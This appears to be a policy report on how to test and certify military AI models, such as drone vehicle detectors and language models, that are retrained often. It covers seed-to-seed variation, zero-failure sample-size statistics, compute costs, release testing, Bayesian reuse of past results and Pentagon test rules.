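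Unfamiliar test data is a less convincing explanation. In the MultiBERTs results, changing the pretraining seed added 3.5 points of disagreement on ordinary sentence pairs and 6.4 points on the harder pairs in the stress test, but both increases were about 35 percent of the total disagreement.

Pretraining also affects reward models, which score other models' answers during post-training. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that 25 reward models performed similarly on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. Pairs of these models agreed substantially less if their pretraining seeds differed. Reward models built on the same base model also tended to overrate the same answers, so an ensemble of them may do little to remove the base model's errors.

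Larger models might differ less after pretraining. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the PolyPythias runs at each size. At each point in a text, they compared the probabilities p and q that two models gave to every possible next word w, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

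D is zero if the models give identical probabilities. At first the models became more alike, because all of them were learning how common each word is. Then they grew apart as each began to use the surrounding text in its own way, even though every model was still improving at prediction. After about 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, they slowly became more alike again. Larger models did so faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

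The BERT results fit this pattern, since the variance from pretraining fell from 0.017 in the smallest model to 0.007 in the largest. But Fehlauer and colleagues studied no model above 410 million weights, and they found that predictions of common words became similar across seeds while predictions of rare words ended up less similar than at the start of training. A military model might therefore be least repeatable on unusual place names or equipment, even if its average predictions hardly change from run to run.

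### Base models that look alike

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that similar models can respond differently to the same further training. If so, an authority would be wrong to treat a supplier's new base model as interchangeable with the old one just because the two score the same.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made copies of a partly pretrained model with 1 billion weights and trained each one further on a different kind of text. The extra text amounted to about 1 percent of what the model had already seen. All copies then received identical training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Afterward, a copy given extra web text and one given extra text about safety scored within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions.

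The researchers next trained both copies on the same pairs of better and worse answers, a common final step that often weakens refusals. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. This gap was stable across three seeds, but it nearly disappeared when the extra text was a much smaller fraction of the earlier training. The gap came from a difference in data, which a supplier could introduce late in pretraining without affecting the scores a customer would check.

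Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a similar effect from the seed alone. They pretrained 278 small models on artificial statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two of them are. They then fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The training examples used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the stress test mixed the two groups.

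The models' pretraining errors were within 5 percent of each other. After fine-tuning, the median model answered 89 percent of familiar problems correctly, but accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less, except for models near the border between good and bad. Picking the 27 base models with the lowest pretraining error hardly helped, since only 2 of them did well on the mixed problems, compared with 15 of all 278.

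Yang and Park also tested the cause by training a poor model to copy a good one's internal representation of the cities. After fine-tuning, the poor model did much better on the mixed problems. Training it to copy the good model's outputs didn't help. The task is artificial and the models are tiny, so the numbers won't carry over to a working system. But the result explains why tests of a base model's behavior may not show how it will respond to post-training.

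### Retraining only the last stage

The case for certifying post-training alone is strongest when the base model stays fixed and the data barely changes. The authority would record the base model's exact weights and define the pipeline A as everything that follows. If the model behaves like those in the refusal experiment, each new version will fail on nearly the same prompts as the last, so thorough testing of one version is good evidence about the next.

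Checking this would also be practical for the authority. For the models in the refusal experiment, one pretraining run took about 745 GPU-hours and one post-training run about 30. Measuring the spread across 25 post-training runs would therefore take about as much computing as pretraining one base model.

In a war, this consistency helps an enemy who learns which requests one version wrongly answers, because most of that knowledge will remain useful after the next round of post-training. Changing the seed won't remove a weakness that comes from the base model.

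Using the same base model does not ensure consistent results if the last stage of training is unstable. The accuracies from 0 to 66 percent on the grammar test all came from one base model, and Jordan found real differences in accuracy among repeated fine-tunings of BERT-large. Refusals can vary too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five fine-tunings of a 1-billion-weight Llama model on the same data gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

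New post-training data is a bigger problem, because it is usually the reason for retraining. Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the examples, so their correlation of 0.984 doesn't apply to a model also trained on last month's reports. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions weakened refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals weakened consistently more in some categories, including malware and fraud, than in others. A unit that adds new data should therefore test refusals again by category, even if the base model and every setting are the same.

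If the supplier replaces the base model, the certificate should lapse, even when the new one comes from the same data, code and seed.

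## How many retrained models a pipeline certificate must rest on

To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of a pipeline's models meet a requirement, an authority must train 299 models and see every one pass. That is probably affordable for a small vehicle detector but very expensive for a language model trained from scratch. The result covers only future runs that resemble the tested ones, and runs on new data may not. Testing each model before release can keep the share of bad models just as low with far fewer training runs, provided the test covers the conditions that matter.

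### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the authority trains n detectors independently and tests each against the requirement R. Let p be the true share of the pipeline's models that fail R, which nobody knows. One model passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 20 percent, ten detectors would all pass about 11 percent of the time, so ten passes can't rule that out. If p were 30 percent, they would all pass less than 3 percent of the time. By the usual convention, the authority rules out any p that would give a clean record less than a 5 percent chance. The largest p left solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

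95% upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Solving for n instead gives the number of passes needed to show that the failing share is at most δ:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − δ)

The right side is 58.4 for δ = 0.05 and 298.1 for δ = 0.01, so the authority needs 59 passes in the first case and 299 in the second. Quality Digest calls this formula the success run theorem and describes it as one of the most common ways to justify a sample size. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, gives the same calculation for the Army Research Laboratory, along with versions that allow failures. Showing 90 percent reliability takes 29 tests with no failure or 46 with one. By the same method, showing 99 percent takes 473 runs if one fails.

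| Runs, all passing | 95% upper bound on the failing share | Chance that the next 52 models all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4% |
| 3 | 63% | 7% |
| 10 | 26% | 17% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 50% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 66% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 85% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 91% |

The last column is for a unit that retrains every week for a year. It uses a formula from *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (Benedict, 1968) for a chain that fails if any link fails. If every failure rate was equally likely before testing, then after n passes and no failures, the probability that the next N items all pass is (n + 1)/(N + n + 1). This assumption is pessimistic for a mature pipeline, but the formula shows that a short record without failures gives little assurance about a long series of models.

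If bad training runs are rare, a small sample can easily miss them. Two of the 50 PolyPythias language models (4 percent) were outliers. If that is the true rate, a sample of ten runs would contain no outliers about two-thirds of the time.

Good pipelines can also fail the demonstration. If 0.5 percent of a pipeline's models fail, half the rate the authority tolerates, there is only a 22 percent chance that all 299 runs will pass. To have a 90 percent chance of success, the developer needs a pipeline that fails about once in 2,800 runs. If the authority accepted only 70 percent confidence, the level Benedict favored for aerospace ordnance, 120 runs without a failure would be enough to show that at least 99 percent of the pipeline's models pass.

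Using the scores themselves, instead of only pass or fail, can reduce the number of runs needed. For normally distributed scores, the earlier margin of 2.33 standard deviations applies only if the authority knows their mean and spread. If it has to estimate both from its own runs, the margin needed for 95 percent confidence rises to about 10.6 measured standard deviations with three runs, 4.0 with ten and 2.9 with fifty. The original TNO vehicle detector scored eight standard deviations above a hypothetical threshold of 50, which would not be enough with only three runs.

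Benedict describes the same choice for explosive devices. Showing 99.9 percent reliability at 70 percent confidence takes about 1,200 pass-or-fail tests, but perhaps only six if engineers measure a quantity and assume its distribution. He warns that extrapolating from such an assumption to rare extremes can be grossly misleading. The warning applies to a pipeline certificate because it has to account for rare bad runs.

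### What repeated runs cost

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their random starting weights. Each run used 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs for about two and a half days, or about 15,300 GPU-hours. Training 299 such models would take about 4.6 million GPU-hours and occupy the same cluster for about two years. It would cost about $14 million at $3 per GPU-hour, the price that *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) assumes. The Pentagon could pay that once, but it would have to pay again whenever the supplier changed the training pipeline, and many current models are far larger and would cost more to train.

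Researchers rarely repeat a training run even a few times. *SPICE* (2026), a study of pretraining spread over many machines, used one seed for each configuration because of the cost. It notes that other recent pretraining studies do the same. If the authority tests only one model and it passes, that result rules out only a failure rate above 95 percent among the pipeline's models.

Smaller models and shorter training take less compute. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports the compute used to pretrain two smaller models, and *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports the compute used to adapt a 7-billion-weight model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The processors differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

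| Training | GPU-hours per run | 59 runs | 299 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 7 billion weights | 15,300 | 900,000 | 4.6 million |
| Pretraining, 3 billion weights | 6,300 | 370,000 | 1.9 million |
| Pretraining, 1.7 billion weights | 790 | 47,000 | 240,000 |
| LoRA post-training, 7 billion weights | 5.8 | 340 | 1,700 |

Repeating LoRA post-training 299 times would cost about $5,000 at the same price, so the number of runs is no obstacle if the base model stays fixed. Testing may then cost more than training. Madaan and colleagues needed eight GPUs for about three and a half hours to put one model through 13 tests, or about 28 GPU-hours, almost five times as many as a LoRA run takes.

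A vehicle detector also takes little compute to retrain. If one run took 10 GPU-hours, 299 runs would occupy 32 GPUs for about four days. A unit could do this when it adopts a new training recipe, but not every week. Labeling enough footage for the tests would probably take longer than the training.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the n runs are independent, and engineers can violate this assumption without noticing. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, several training methods produced identical scores with different seeds because a software bug kept the seeds from having any effect. One method scored exactly 51.18 percent with all three seeds. After the researchers fixed the bug and retrained, the least stable methods had standard deviations above 1.7 points. An authority that counted 299 passes from the faulty code would have tested the same model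 299 times.

New data is a more serious problem, because no matter how many detectors the authority trains on the March footage, it cannot tell from them how much the April detector differs.

The authority could instead train on footage from many past months and test the results, but its sample size would then be closer to the number of months than to the number of runs. Twenty-four months without a failure give an upper bound of about 12 percent on the failure rate, and a unit that retrains weekly would need nearly six years to collect 299 separate weeks. Even that assumes that next week resembles a randomly chosen past week, which is false if the enemy paints its trucks in response to the detector.

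Each pass is also the verdict of an imperfect test. Suppose the test catches only a share c of the models that truly fail R. A run then passes with probability 1 − cp, and the bound becomes

p ≤ (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / c

After 299 passes, the upper bound on the share of bad models is 1.1 percent if the test catches 90 percent of them, 2 percent if it catches half, and 10 percent if it catches one in ten. If the bad models fail only in snow and the test contains no snow, the test catches none of them and 299 passes provide no bound.

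Training more models does not correct for an unrepresentative test set, because all the models answer the same questions. The ten models of Madaan and colleagues averaged 70.08 percent on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. But the limited number of questions made each model's score uncertain by about 0.9 points either way. If the requirement were 69.7 percent, nearly every model would pass, though their accuracy on new questions could easily be below it. Reducing this risk requires more test questions or a wider margin above the requirement.

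Noise can also make good models fail. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that repeating the same mathematics tests on the same language models gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on tests of only 30 or 40 questions. If a good model fails by chance just 1 percent of the time, a pipeline that produces only good models has a 5 percent chance of 299 passes in a row. Developers would have a strong reason to ask for an easier test or another attempt. The authority therefore needs to fix the number of runs and the rule for failures before it sees any results.

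### Testing each model before release

Suppose 5 percent of a pipeline's models are bad, and a release test catches 90 percent of those while passing every good model. Of 1,000 trained models, 50 are bad. The test stops 45 and lets 5 through, so 955 models reach the field and about 0.5 percent of them are bad. In general, if b is the share of bad models before testing and c is the share of these that the test catches, then

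bad share after testing = b(1 − c) / (1 − bc)

To show by repeated runs alone that no more than 0.5 percent of models are bad, an authority would need 598 clean runs.

The comparison is a little unfair because it treats b and c as known, but the zero-failure bound can limit both. Fifty-nine clean runs show that b is at most about 5.5 percent, allowing for bad models that the test misses. To show that c is at least 90 percent, the authority needs the test to catch all of 29 bad models. Engineers can make these deliberately, for example by training detectors on misplaced boxes. Together, these results would mean that at most about 0.6 percent of released models are bad, a lower limit than 299 clean runs alone can establish. The 29 bad models are the weak point, since a deliberately damaged detector may be easier to catch than one that an unlucky seed has made slightly worse in fog.

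Testing each model also protects better than a pipeline certificate when the pipeline has changed. If the April data raises the share of bad models to 20 percent and the test still catches 90 percent of them, the share among released models rises only to 2.4 percent. With a pipeline certificate and no further testing, the certificate would still state the old figure even though 20 percent of fielded models would be bad.

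But this protection depends on what the test covers. Suppose half of the 50 bad models fail only in snow, and the release test has no snowy footage. All 25 of those pass, along with two or three of the others, so 2.8 percent of released models are bad. If all 50 fail only in snow, the test stops none of them. Testing each model still has an advantage, because the tester can add conditions seen last week, such as snow or stripes, before the next release, while a certificate rests on tests from when it was granted.

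A unit in a hurry may want to shorten this step. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), written for the Pentagon's operational test office, says that as development accelerates, teams may repeat tests of the complete system without first testing the model extensively. Flying a drone over a few trucks checks whether the parts work together, but it covers few of the scenes where a retrained detector might have become worse.

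### Approving the factory and still sampling each lot

When armies buy ammunition, they already approve the production process and keep testing its output. A US defense procurement clause in *Subpart 46.2* requires contractors to test production lots even after the government has approved the first article, an early example of the product.

*Testing at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground ensures the reliability of munitions* (Schauer, 2022) describes the Precision Guidance Kit, a screw-on fuze that turns an ordinary artillery shell into a guided one. The proving ground tested the fuze extensively during development and still tests samples of newly made ones. For artillery rounds, testers measure the shell's speed and how widely the shots scatter, and they check the gun tube for residue (Schauer, 2020, *Ensuring the reliability of munitions*). Materials and workmanship can vary from lot to lot even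 if the design is the same.

Each training run of a model is comparable to a production lot of shells. Shells within a lot differ, so testers must fire a sample and infer the quality of the rest. Copies of a trained detector are identical, so testers can use one copy and need only decide how many scenes to test it on. The results apply to every drone that carries the detector. Because testing destroys nothing, 1,200 tests are much easier to afford for a detector than for an explosive device, though someone still has to label the footage. The drawback is that every copy has the same faults. A poor lot of shells may contain only a few duds, but if a detector misses striped trucks, every drone that carries it will miss them.

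Small samples from each lot are much better at detecting large increases in defects than slight ones. With five samples and no failures allowed, a lot in which half the items are defective passes 3 percent of the time, while a lot with 10 percent defective passes 59 percent. Benedict traces such sampling to Western Electric and Bell Telephone engineers in the 1920s, whose suppliers had track records. If most earlier shipments were at least 98 percent reliable and a rare bad one was around 80 percent, a small sample gave the customer a good chance of noticing the bad one. A quick release test could likewise detect a bad model from a pipeline with a long record of good ones, but it gives much less assurance about a new pipeline.

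### Counting old test results at a discount

A retrained detector usually resembles its predecessor, so starting every test from nothing wastes evidence. Bayesian statistics offers a way to reuse it. The tester describes what is known before the new test as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the new results. A power prior includes the old results but gives them less weight, by raising their likelihood L to a power a between 0 and 1:

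prior after old tests ∝ L(old results)ᵃ × original prior

For simple counts, this means counting each old test as a fraction of a test. Suppose the March detector found 930 of 1,000 trucks in snow, and the April detector has been tested on only 100. If every detection rate was equally likely before any testing, the estimates for April are as follows.

| Weight a on the March results | April finds 92 of 100 | April finds 80 of 100 |
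|---|---|---|
| 1 (count in full) | 92.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.2 | 92.4% | 88.4% |
| 0 (ignore) | 91.2% | 79.4% |

If the two detectors perform alike, counting the old results in full narrows the 95 percent range around April's estimate from about 5.5 points either way to 1.5. But the old results hide the decline if the April detector is worse. Counted in full, they would make a detector that missed a fifth of the trucks appear to meet a 90 percent requirement.

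The result therefore depends heavily on the weight given to earlier tests. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (2023) compares a fixed weight, which the tester chooses, with a normalized power prior, which estimates the weight along with the other unknowns. The estimated weight tends to fall when the old and new results disagree. Estimating the weight requires fewer assumptions from the tester but much more computing. The report applies both methods to the Stryker, a family of armored vehicles, combining results from developmental tests with those from later operational tests. It also examines how many miles of driving the Army could have avoided by stopping once the evidence was strong enough.

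*A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation* (Krometis, Provost and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same vehicles, measures how much each assumption influenced the reliability estimates. It concludes that combining the data is promising but needs careful assumptions that testers can justify. In its guidance *Bayesian Methods*, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, likewise accepts the use of earlier results but asks testers to understand both the system and the statistics. An authority that doesn't trust any single prior can use a more cautious method. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the worst-case probability, across a collection of priors, that software will keep running without failure.

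Reusing evidence is easiest to defend when there is a separate reason to think the new system is at least as good as the old. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes earlier work in which evidence that a replacement system is "no worse" than the old one supports claims about the replacement's reliability. For a detector, low churn on familiar footage could provide some of that evidence. For a language model, the weight given to old results should depend on what the supplier retrained. Old results should count for much less after a change of base model, given how much a new pretraining run changed refusals in the experiment by Chang and colleagues.

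An estimated weight cannot replace this judgment when the new test is small, because a hundred trucks give only a rough idea of how well the April detector agrees with the March one. Each condition should also have its own weight. Agreement on green trucks in summer is a reason to reuse the March results for that condition, but not to skip the test on striped trucks in snow.

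## Pentagon rules for software processes and for changed AI systems

The Pentagon already approves some software teams' processes instead of each release, under an arrangement called continuous authorization to operate. This approval mainly covers cybersecurity. Separate rules call for new tests when an AI system changes, but officials largely decide how much testing to do. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing acknowledges that repeated training runs on the same data can produce different models, but it doesn't set a number of runs or a limit on how much the models may differ.

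### Continuous authorization to operate

Software normally needs an authorization to operate before it can run on a Pentagon network. An official reviews the system's defenses against intruders and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The authorization typically lasts up to three years, and a major change can require a new one. This works for software that changes once a year, but not for a team that releases new versions daily.

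Under continuous authorization, the official approves the platform the software runs on, the process the team uses to build it, and the people who do the work. The team can then release new versions without seeking approval again. A February 2022 Pentagon memorandum set three main conditions. The team must monitor its security controls continuously, be able to respond to an attack in real time, and use an approved design for its automated build system. Such a system typically scans each version for known vulnerabilities, runs the team's tests, and lists every outside component.

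Under continuous authorization, therefore, the build system still tests every new version, and the official gives up only the personal review of each one. An AI training pipeline authorized in the same way would still have to test each model automatically.

The tests would also have to be different, because security checks reveal almost nothing about how well a model works. If engineers retrain a vehicle detector and leave the surrounding software alone, a security scan will probably give the same result even if the new detector misses every striped truck. Continuous authorization can still help show that the weights came from the approved pipeline and that nobody altered them on the way to the drone.

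The reasoning behind it suits written code better than learned weights. A programmer who changes how a map displays place names edits a few lines, and a colleague can read them and test the functions that use them. Small edits sometimes break distant parts of a program, but most of the program stays unchanged. Retraining can shift nearly every weight in a detector, and nobody can read the new weights to find out what changed. Two builds of the same source code also normally behave alike, but Summers and Dinneen found that two models trained on the same data can disagree on a tenth of their answers.

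The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly distinguishes AI that follows rules written by people from machine learning. It treats the first as "just software", for which standard software tests are enough. Machine learning needs different tests because its risks depend on how developers trained the model. An aircraft's behavior changes sharply near the speed of sound, and testers know from physics to expect this. For most learned models, no theory predicts where such a sudden change will occur, so good results at two test points are weak evidence about the conditions between them.

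AI tools now produce more code, which may increase the number of releases a team has to check. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8, 2026. People can read AI-generated code and test it one function at a time, so the case for approving the process applies more easily to this code than to a retrained detector.

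### Which rules apply to a retrained model

Three documents matter most when an AI system changes. DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets binding policy for weapons that choose targets or help an operator choose them. DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024) sets procedures for operational testing, which examines whether a system works for its users under realistic conditions. The 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems gives advice on developmental testing, which is done while engineers are still building or changing a system.

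| Document | Does retraining lead to new tests? | Who decides how much? | Does it mention variation between runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD, Directive 3000.09 | Yes, "appropriate" tests for any change after initial operational testing | DOT&E, the operational test office | No |
| DoD, Manual 5000.101 | Yes, under a plan written in advance | Test organizations, and the program manager after fielding | Yes, as something planners should consider |
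| DoD, AI guidebook | Possibly, depending on the change | Testers and program managers, since it is only advice | Not among its five recurring challenges |

Many military models fall outside the directive. It doesn't cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it wouldn't apply to a detector on an unarmed scout drone, even if an artillery unit later fired at what the detector found. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Under that definition, retraining the scout's detector could count as changing a weapon system.

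The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as a vehicle detector does. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It therefore has no procedures for a language model that summarizes intelligence reports, whether or not the supplier retrains it.

### What the weapons directive requires

Under DoD's 2023 directive, a weapon that changes after its initial operational test must undergo "appropriate" testing, as DOT&E directs, to make sure the change has not weakened critical safety features. Testers must use the best methods available to the Pentagon and automate them whenever feasible. The rule covers "any further changes", which presumably includes new weights. But the directive doesn't define "appropriate", and the stated purpose of the testing is limited to safety features. A detector could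 keep all of those, such as an operator's ability to call off an attack, and still find fewer trucks than the version it replaced.

DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required a regression test after any software change, to check that the new version still did what the old one did. The 2023 update, which Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) calls the first major one since 2012, dropped that wording. The new wording lets testers choose methods better suited to machine learning, but it also makes a light test easier to justify because the directive no longer sets a minimum.

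DOT&E can order more testing when a change creates a new "operating state" or alters how the weapon can move between states. A drone might have states for searching, tracking and attacking. The rule clearly applies if a programmer adds a state in which the drone waits over a road. Retraining the detector would normally leave the states and the permitted moves between them unchanged, but it would change which vehicles cause the drone to move from searching to tracking. The rule fits this kind of change poorly, even though it may matter far more to the people on the road than the added state would.

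The directive also requires three high-ranking officials to review and approve many autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to do so again before fielding. Weapons that only attack targets an operator has selected are exempt, as are some defensive systems. A modified weapon needs another review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved.

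This is the closest the directive comes to pipeline certification, because one approval can cover later versions of a weapon. A detector retrained with a new seed would presumably stay within the approval, since its design and purpose are the same, but officials would have no measurement of how differently it behaves. If the enemy puts zebra stripes on its trucks, the expected countermeasures have changed, and someone must judge whether the change is substantial. A program that expects frequent retraining has a reason to describe countermeasures broadly in its first application, so that later changes stay within the approval. A working group can advise on whether a new review is necessary. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

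The Pentagon could define "substantially" more precisely by measuring churn. For example, it could require another review whenever a new model's answers differ from the approved model's on more than 5 percent of a fixed set of difficult scenes. The current criteria concern what a weapon is and where it will operate, so two models with the same design and mission can behave very differently without triggering a review.

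The directive encourages retraining in one respect. Before fielding, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Testers must also confirm that its algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". A program could satisfy this by quickly retraining its detector once, but a single successful run is very weak evidence about later ones.

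The directive sets no numerical limit on failures either. It requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected and makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It does not give a value for δ or a precise requirement R for the pipeline claim, P(h meets R) ≥ 1 − δ, so each program would have to set both.

### What the testing manual requires

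DoD's manual comes much closer to addressing retraining. It requires test plans to explain when, how and how often developers train the models, including any training during the tests. The plans must also identify which tests follow training and track the versions of both data and models. For a detector that a unit retrains every week, the test organization would therefore approve a schedule of tests in advance and apply it to each new version, much as armies test each lot of ammunition.

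Under the manual, planning "will consider" that training can produce "different models for the same set of training inputs over multiple training runs". This describes run-to-run variation clearly, and few rules mention it. It is less clear how much the manual requires, because the instruction appears in a list of things that testing "may include". A test team could comply by training a detector 50 times and measuring how much its performance in snow varies, or by only adding a paragraph to the plan.

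Another item in the same list could make the problem worse. It allows developers to repeat training until the model reaches the required score. Suppose a weak pipeline produces detectors that each have a 20 percent chance of reaching that score by luck. The chance that at least one of five will reach it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

so the developers would have a two-in-three chance of a passing detector without having improved anything. A plan that reported only the successful run would hide the four failures, which are the best available evidence about the next run.

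To guard against this, the manual calls for an independent test dataset that testers never share with developers. The dataset must contain no examples from the other datasets, must include both familiar conditions and conditions that differ from the training data, and should grow over time. A detector that passed the developers' test by luck would probably do worse on these unseen scenes. The protection weakens if developers learn the results every week and adjust the next model accordingly.

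After a system is fielded, its program manager decides which events will trigger another operational test. The manager knows the system well but is also responsible for its budget and schedule, which is a reason to set a high threshold for retesting. For programs on its oversight list, DOT&E reviews test plans and must approve any departure from the manual. Other programs have less outside supervision.

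Engineers often compress a model to fit it on a small computer, and the manual calls for testers to evaluate the effects of compression. Testing the original detector on a large server would not be enough, since the compressed version may give different results. Testers must also support ways to detect shifts in the data and to return to an earlier version when a new one performs badly.

Differential testing, one of the methods the manual mentions, would suit retraining particularly well. Testers give the same inputs to two similar programs and treat any disagreement as a possible fault. Applying this method to the March and April detectors would amount to measuring churn.

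### What the guidebooks and frameworks add

DoD's AI guidebook says continual retraining fundamentally changes what a test can show. Because models keep changing, it concludes that "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past" and that an evaluation must apply beyond the versions tested. A pipeline certificate relies on essentially the same claim. The guidebook recommends supporting that claim with a wider range of evidence, but warns that this will probably increase costs and delay schedules.

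The guidebook's advice on fielded systems is more tentative. The data and the revised model may need to go through verification, validation and accreditation again after a deliberate change to the model, depending on what changed. Verification checks whether the model learned its task, validation checks whether it suits the mission, and accreditation is official approval for a particular use. The guidebook also advises programs to consider whether they must reconfirm that the weapon complies with Directive 3000.09. When the guidebook appeared in February 2025, the military services had not published procedures for accrediting machine learning models, so program managers had no common standard for accrediting a retrained detector.

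The guidebook's list of recurring challenges includes unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input and a complex dependence on training data. All three can occur in a single model. The list doesn't include variation between training runs, although a common method the guidebook describes could help to measure it. In k-fold cross-validation, developers divide their data into k parts and use one pipeline to train k models, leaving out a different part each time. Testers could run all k models on snowy footage to see how much they differ, without training any more. The models would differ in data as well as seed, which is closer to what happens when a unit retrains than a change of seed alone.

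Developers usually discard these five models and train a final one on all the data. The final model comes from a new training run, so the scores of the five are only indirect evidence about it. The guidebook also recommends testing worst-case as well as average performance whenever a model keeps learning, since a retrained detector can improve on average while getting worse in a particular situation.

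A companion volume, DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), is also advisory and covers military systems that act on their own in the physical world. It favors continuous testing over a single test at the end of development, and it includes testing after the military has accepted a system. It notes that removing the human operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. If nobody is steering the drone, a person is less likely to catch a retrained detector's mistake before it has consequences, so the release test matters more.

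The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has approached the same problem by building test software. Its slide deck *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describes a set of software libraries that connect tests directly to the tools developers use to train and release models, and calls this especially relevant as retraining and fine-tuning become more frequent. These tools make it easier to test each model, but someone still has to choose the test scenes and decide what score is good enough.

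The Pentagon's toolkit for responsible AI also addresses the opposite risk, that teams retrain too rarely. Under a checklist in DoD's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, teams should make sure they retrain their models often enough to keep them relevant. An old model can be as dangerous as an untested new one, so a test process that discourages retraining carries its own risk.

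How often to test depends on how often the model changes. *Tailorable Risk Informed AI Test Evaluation Strategy* (Lanus, 2025) recommends a single test for a system that never changes and tests at fixed intervals for one that developers update periodically, for example every night after retraining. Tests that are less frequent than the updates will miss faults. If a unit retrains every week but tests only once a month, 40 of its 52 detectors a year would enter service untested. If 5 percent of the pipeline's models are bad, about two of those 40 would be bad.

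Some advice to testers concerns the process more than the model. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) includes a checklist that covers whether a program has procedures for replacing its model. If so, an AI specialist should examine them. Otherwise, testers should ask the developers to retrain and redeploy a model during live testing, which would reveal practical problems, such as a drone that can't load the new weights in the field. Like the directive's test of rapid reprogramming, this exercise shows that the team can produce another model, but not that later models will be as good.

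### Changes in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set a 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available. Adopting one is a much larger change than retraining a detector on last month's footage. A new frontier model often has a new base model, so results from the old model would be poor evidence about the new one. The 2024 manual doesn't cover most frontier models because they are generative, so the Pentagon's operational testers have the least guidance for the models with the tightest deadline.

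Thirty days is enough for a lot of automated testing, which can take hours for a language model. Tests with soldiers or analysts take much longer, because people have to learn the system and use it in realistic exercises. A military that met the deadline might know how well the model answers questions but very little about how its staff will act on the answers.

The strategy also created a board that can waive test requirements not set by statute. The board can't waive the operational testing that federal law requires for major weapon programs. Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101 are internal policies, though they partly carry out federal law. The board may therefore be able to waive much of what they require after retraining, including the plan for testing each new version.

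The Pentagon also moved to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Such broad permission makes the requirement R harder for a tester to write, because a supplier may have tested its model on office work while a military user applies it to choosing targets.

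On June 5, 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by September 3) and to review it every year. CSIS notes that this is the directive's first fixed schedule for revision. The update could change any of the 2023 provisions on testing and senior review. It could also settle whether new weights count as a change to a weapon's "system algorithms", which the 2023 version leaves open.

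A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked what the Pentagon would do to offset those risks if the new text sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he was concerned about unintended harm to Americans and allies. Faster revision doesn't necessarily weaken the policy, since an annual review could also add tests for retrained models. But Gallego's question is the right one, because a shorter test needs other evidence to replace what it leaves out.

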